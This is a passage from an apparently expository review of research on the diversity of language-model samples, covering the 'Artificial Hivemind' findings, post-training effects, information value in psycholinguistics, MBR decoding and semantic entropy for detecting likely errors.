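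Each text in that study had its own prompt, so the total variance combines differences between prompts with differences among possible answers to the same prompt. A model that writes about every subject in one style would have a low total even if it varied as much as people, or more, on any single prompt. So the result for fiction doesn't contradict the 2023 finding that GPT-2's stories varied too much in syntax. Neither newer study covers translation or simplification, the two tasks in which the 2023 generators varied too little.

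### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Several widely discussed claims about uniform output come from studies that collected no human answers to the same prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the semantic probe's cosine distance. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

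Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, answers from 25 models formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. The researchers concluded that models repeat themselves and, more worryingly, one another, so using several models may add little variety.

For comparison, answers to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. The researchers therefore took answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs with different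 ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the idea in each answer.

The typical similarity of these pairs with different ideas was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8 with the labels and 32% with the clusters. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of all pairs for the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a decoding algorithm meant to increase diversity. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than it appears in the comparison with unrelated requests.

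The time metaphors are more concentrated than two groups would imply. Of the original models' answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% a weaver. Of 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Asking the newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés spread their answers much more widely in the embedding space, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of that spread may reflect differences in wording.

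The river is a very old human metaphor, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by asking crowdworkers to answer three prompts, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Both papers measure the self-variability of models, which the 2023 study calls M, but not the variability of people, which it calls H.

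### What post-training changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A later stage often trains the model to favor answers that raters preferred, commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO).

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that shared enough word pairs. The base model's ten answers all fell into one group on 1.0% of questions, and the tuned model's did on 28.5%. Diversity fell by a factor of 2.6. Because this comparison uses two versions of one model, it is better evidence about post-training than the comparison of unrelated story models.

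The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. The share of questions with a single group was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, two other tuned models. In one model that Liu followed through its training, the share rose from 0.0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% after DPO, so Liu blames DPO. But another model, Tülu 3, had a share of only 0.5% after DPO and a further stage of reinforcement learning. The study has no human baseline, and many of these questions have one correct answer, which ten well-informed people would also agree on. A fall in diversity could therefore bring a model closer to people or take it further away.

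Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, place the origin earlier. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests to four models after each stage of post-training. For most requests, the responses already had an average similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages raised it only modestly. However, a similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence of repeated ideas, because Schaeffer and colleagues, using the same embedding model, found about the same similarity between different ideas.

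Fortier and colleagues' experiments with metaphors are more informative because they count the ideas themselves. With a plain prompt, the Llama 3.1 8B base model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." to the start, as if an assistant were answering, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The model therefore had this preference before any post-training.

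Fortier and colleagues also added single metaphors to a small fine-tuning set. One example was enough to make an already popular comparison dominate, with shares of 48% to 92% depending on the topic. One example of an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, did not have this effect. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a convergence but not introduce one. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned an implausible comparison from five to seven copies.

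These findings are compatible with Liu's. A base model can favor an answer only in some contexts, and post-training can make it give that answer almost every time. Base models learn such tendencies largely from text that people wrote, so models may often answer with the river because people do. Whether 87% is too high depends on how many people would also choose the river.

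## What a generator's samples can be used for

*What Comes Next?* used samples to test the generators that produced them. Researchers have also used samples to predict how people react to a sentence, choose which answer to give a user, and detect answers that are probably wrong.

### Predicting how people react to a sentence

Readers slow down at words they did not expect. Psycholinguists usually measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. For a whole utterance, they combine the surprisals of its tokens, but this can make an utterance seem surprising only because there are many ways to express the same thing. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten ways of saying yes to a request. Each has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, even though agreement itself has a probability of 1 and therefore a surprisal of zero.

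In *Information Value*, Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023) replace the probability with a distance. They sample between 10 and 100 alternative utterances from a generator for the same context. They measure how far the real utterance is from each one, using lexical, syntactic and semantic distances like those in *What Comes Next?*, and take either the average or the smallest. In the example, all the ways of saying yes are close in meaning, so each has a low semantic information value.

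They tested the measure on five English datasets. In Switchboard (phone calls) and DailyDialog (written conversations), people rated how plausible a reply was. In CLASP, people rated the acceptability of Wikipedia sentences damaged to varying degrees by machine translation into another language and back. Provo and Brown contain reading times. The table gives rank correlations, where a value further from zero means a better prediction.

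| Dataset | People's response | Information value | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Ratings | −0.702 (semantic) | −0.506 |
| DailyDialog | Ratings | −0.584 (semantic) | −0.457 |
| CLASP | Ratings | −0.234 (syntactic) | −0.559 |
| Provo | Reading times | 0.421 (syntactic) | 0.495 |
| Brown | Reading times | 0.223 (lexical) | 0.220 |

Information value did better in dialogue, and surprisal did better on CLASP and Provo. Each figure comes from the best of many variants, chosen on the same data. Across generators and sampling settings, semantic information value ranged from about −0.4 to −0.7 on Switchboard and from −0.3 to −0.6 on DailyDialog, so its weaker variants did no better than the best surprisal variant. The dialogue ratings also favor a semantic measure, because nine of the ten replies rated for each conversation came from random places in the corpus, so most were probably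 off topic.

In dialogue, the smallest distance predicted ratings better than the average distance did. People apparently find a reply acceptable if it resembles one thing somebody might have said, even if it is far from the rest. For reading times in Provo, adding information value to surprisal increased the gain in model fit by 58%, so the two measures capture partly different things. In Switchboard, surprisal added almost nothing to information value.

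The method needs a generator because nobody can list the replies a listener expects. Giulianelli and colleagues justify using generated replies instead by citing *What Comes Next?* (2023) as evidence that generators match human variability, including in the kinds of speech act they produce. That evidence is weak for dialogue, because DialoGPT's replies varied too much and there was no human control group to compare them with. *What Comes Next?* also measured what people write rather than what they expect to read.

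However, information value can work even when the generator's samples don't closely match what people say. If every sampled reply is 0.05 too far from the real one, all the scores rise together and the rank correlation stays the same. The ratings are better evidence for the method than the 2023 results. When the researchers sampled alternatives without showing the generator the conversation, the semantic measure's improvement in log-likelihood on DailyDialog fell from 30.4 to 1.4. The samples therefore contain a lot of information about which replies suit a particular conversation.

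### From utterances to single words

Surprisal and information value are closely related. *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel, 2024) describes a measure between the two, which adds the probabilities of other words to a word's own, weighted by how similar they are to it. Suppose that after "BBC wants to change its viewers'" a model gives "habits" a probability of 0.1 and "behavior" 0.3, and the two words have a similarity of 0.8. The surprisal of "habits" is 3.3 bits. Its adjusted surprisal is −log₂(0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 1.6 bits, because the reader was expecting a similar word.

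In *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing*, Giulianelli, Opedal and Cotterell (2024) express such measures with one formula, f(E[g]), where g scores a sampled continuation against the real one, E averages the scores, and f transforms the average. If g is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and f is the negative logarithm, the result is surprisal. If g is a distance and f leaves the average unchanged, the result is information value.

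Giulianelli, Wallbridge, Cotterell and Fernández then applied the idea word by word in *Incremental Alternative Sampling as a Lens into the Temporal and Representational Resolution* (*Journal of Memory and Language*, 2026). *Generalised measures of predictive uncertainty in online language processing* (Giulianelli, 2026) gives the example of a reader who has read "She took his hand and". A language model samples continuations such as "shook it" and "kissed it fervently". The next word is "kissed", so the model samples again and produces "it fervently" and "him tenderly on his forehead". The incremental information value of "kissed" measures how far the word moved the reader's expectations. It is the average distance between the earlier continuations and the later ones, with "kissed" placed in front of the later ones.

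The distances come from the model's internal representations, so researchers can vary how many words ahead they look and which of the model's layers they use, and see which combination best predicts each human response. *Giulianelli, Wallbridge, Cotterell & Fernández (2026)*, an entry in linglib, an online library of linguistics research, gives the main results. The team used four sizes of GPT-2, with 50 samples at each word, and human responses to 1,726 words in context. Looking one word ahead worked best for eye-tracking data, and two words for the N400 and P600, which are electrical brain responses to a word. With whole stories of about 1,000 words, predictions of reading time improved as the team looked further ahead, up to seven words.

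The full model predicted most responses better than surprisal did, except for people's ratings of how predictable a word was and self-paced reading times for single sentences. The full model has a built-in advantage because it combines every horizon with every layer, which makes more than 100 combinations even for the smallest GPT-2. The relationship with the P600 went in the opposite direction from the team's prediction.

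Plain surprisal correlated at up to 0.81 with a version of the new measure that looks three to five words ahead and uses the closest alternative. A model's surprisal at the next word therefore already reflects expectations about several later words, which helps explain why plain surprisal does so well.

Sampled alternatives can also help explain what speakers choose to say. In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair distinguish alternatives that achieve the speaker's goal in other words from those that are merely plausible at that point in the dialogue. They find that a preference for low surprisal among alternatives with the same goal predicts what speakers say.

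### Choosing one answer

Most users want a single answer, but people often prefer other texts to a generator's most probable one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. If similarity is 1 minus distance, this sample has the lowest average information value relative to the rest.

MBR works well in translation, where good answers resemble one another. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) studies tasks in which good answers fall into distinct kinds. In its example, a customer's router keeps dropping its connection, and the support agent in the prompt must write either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Two of the six samples contain steps, three are emails, and one combines steps with an email. Standard MBR returns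 the combined sample, the only one that breaks the instruction.

For example, suppose the similarity is 0.8 between two texts of the same kind, 0.2 between steps and emails, and 0.6 between the mixture and everything.

| Candidate | Similarity to the other five samples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Email | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Mixture | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |

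Eikema and colleagues propose three remedies. A utility cut-off treats similarities below a threshold as zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the averages become 0.16 for steps, 0.32 for emails and 0 for the mixture, so MBR selects an email. Clustering groups the samples by kind and applies MBR within the largest group, here the emails. The structure-embedding method multiplies each similarity by a score for how alike the two texts are in kind. The researchers trained an embedding model to recognize such differences and use it to compute the score.

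To find out how often the problem occurs, they built 3,000 sets of outputs with OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. Each set contained 25 responses for each of four dialogue acts, six emotions or four formats (a sentence, a paragraph, a list or a table). They then checked whether the response MBR chose from the whole set was also the one it would choose from only the responses with the same act, emotion or format. The two choices matched in 36% of cases with BERTScore, a common similarity metric, and in 48% with BLEURT, another metric.

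Those rates are far above the 4% that a random choice within a kind would achieve. The test also counts a second-best response as a failure, however good it is. The more effective remedies, clustering and structure embeddings, raised the rates by 28 to 39 percentage points. But each set had the same number of responses of every kind, so these experiments can't show whether a method chooses the right kind.

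The researchers next tested the methods on real requests, with 30 samples each. Prometheus, a language model trained to evaluate answers, compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and of GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the chosen answers won.

| Test | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
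| AlpacaEval | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.4 |

The gain of 13.7 points on MT-Bench is large, but it amounts to only 11 more wins because the test has 80 questions. It was produced by the cut-off, which had helped least on the constructed sets and slightly lowered the score on the other two tests. If sensitivity to kinds of answer caused the gain, clustering and structure embeddings should have raised the score more. Eikema and colleagues also checked whether the remedies helped more on prompts whose samples varied more in kind, and found no clear trend. The evidence for the remedies is therefore stronger on the constructed sets than in ordinary use.

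All the remedies assume that the samples represent the plausible kinds of answer in sensible proportions. Eikema and colleagues cite *What Comes Next?* as a reason to doubt this. If a model nearly always makes statements where people would often ask questions, choosing from the largest group of its samples will make the imbalance worse.

### Detecting probable errors

Samples can also indicate whether any answer is worth giving. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which treats disagreement in meaning among a model's answers as a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the procedure.

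1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Compare each answer with the groups formed so far. If it implies the answers in a group and they imply it, add it to that group. Otherwise, start a new group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

If nine of ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean Paris and one means Lyon, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the answers split evenly between the two cities, it is 1 bit, and the user should be more suspicious. Answers that differ only in wording don't raise the entropy.

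Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, object that many questions have several good answers. "What is a date?" may refer to a fruit, a day in the calendar or a romantic meeting. A model that gives these three answers equally often has a semantic entropy of 1.6 bits, higher than that of the model whose answers are split between Paris and Lyon, even though all three are right. Semantic entropy therefore does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that existing uncertainty estimators perform close to chance on ambiguous questions.

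Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model makes consistently. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the sampled answers all had the same meaning for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to hallucinations, depending on the dataset, so their semantic entropy was zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets.

Ilia and Aziz propose measuring confidence by how many of the samples are adequate instead of how much they differ. A judge, either a person or a language model, labels each sample as adequate or not, and the confidence score is the share of adequate samples. If the judge accepts eight of ten answers about dates, the score is 0.8, whether the answers describe one sense of the word "date" or three.

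Ilia and Aziz tested this score with four now-obsolete OPT models of 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered questions about short passages (Abg-COQA) and 1,070 ambiguous factual questions (AmbigQA), and continued 100 passages from the Provo Corpus. For Provo, they also replaced each passage with an unrelated one to create cases where the model was likely to fail. They drew ten samples per prompt and checked how well each score separated correct answers from wrong ones.

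The share of adequate samples generally did better than semantic entropy on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, but it had no advantage with the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA. On 50 hand-labeled Abg-COQA questions, it did better even when people, rather than software, grouped the answers for semantic entropy. Five samples worked about as well as ten.

These results depend on the judge. For Abg-COQA, the judge was a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, which agreed with the hand labels on 76% to 77% of samples. Ilia and Aziz did not check the AmbigQA judge by hand. For Provo, they checked 100 continuations. Their reported precision and recall imply that the judge accepted 92 of these, including 23 of the 28 they considered implausible, so it could make a poor generator look reliable.

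The judges were also newer than the OPT models and may have had more knowledge. Ilia and Aziz did not test the same judge on the final answer alone, so it is unclear how much the other nine or ten samples contribute. They also used the judge to choose an answer, by returning a random sample that it had accepted. Compared with the model's usual answer, precision rose for two of the OPT models, stayed the same for one and fell for another.

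The share of adequate samples doesn't measure variety, because a model that repeats one good answer scores 1. Ilia and Aziz suggest that semantic entropy could measure it. If both scores are high, the model has probably learned several good answers, whereas high entropy with few adequate samples suggests that it lacks the relevant knowledge.
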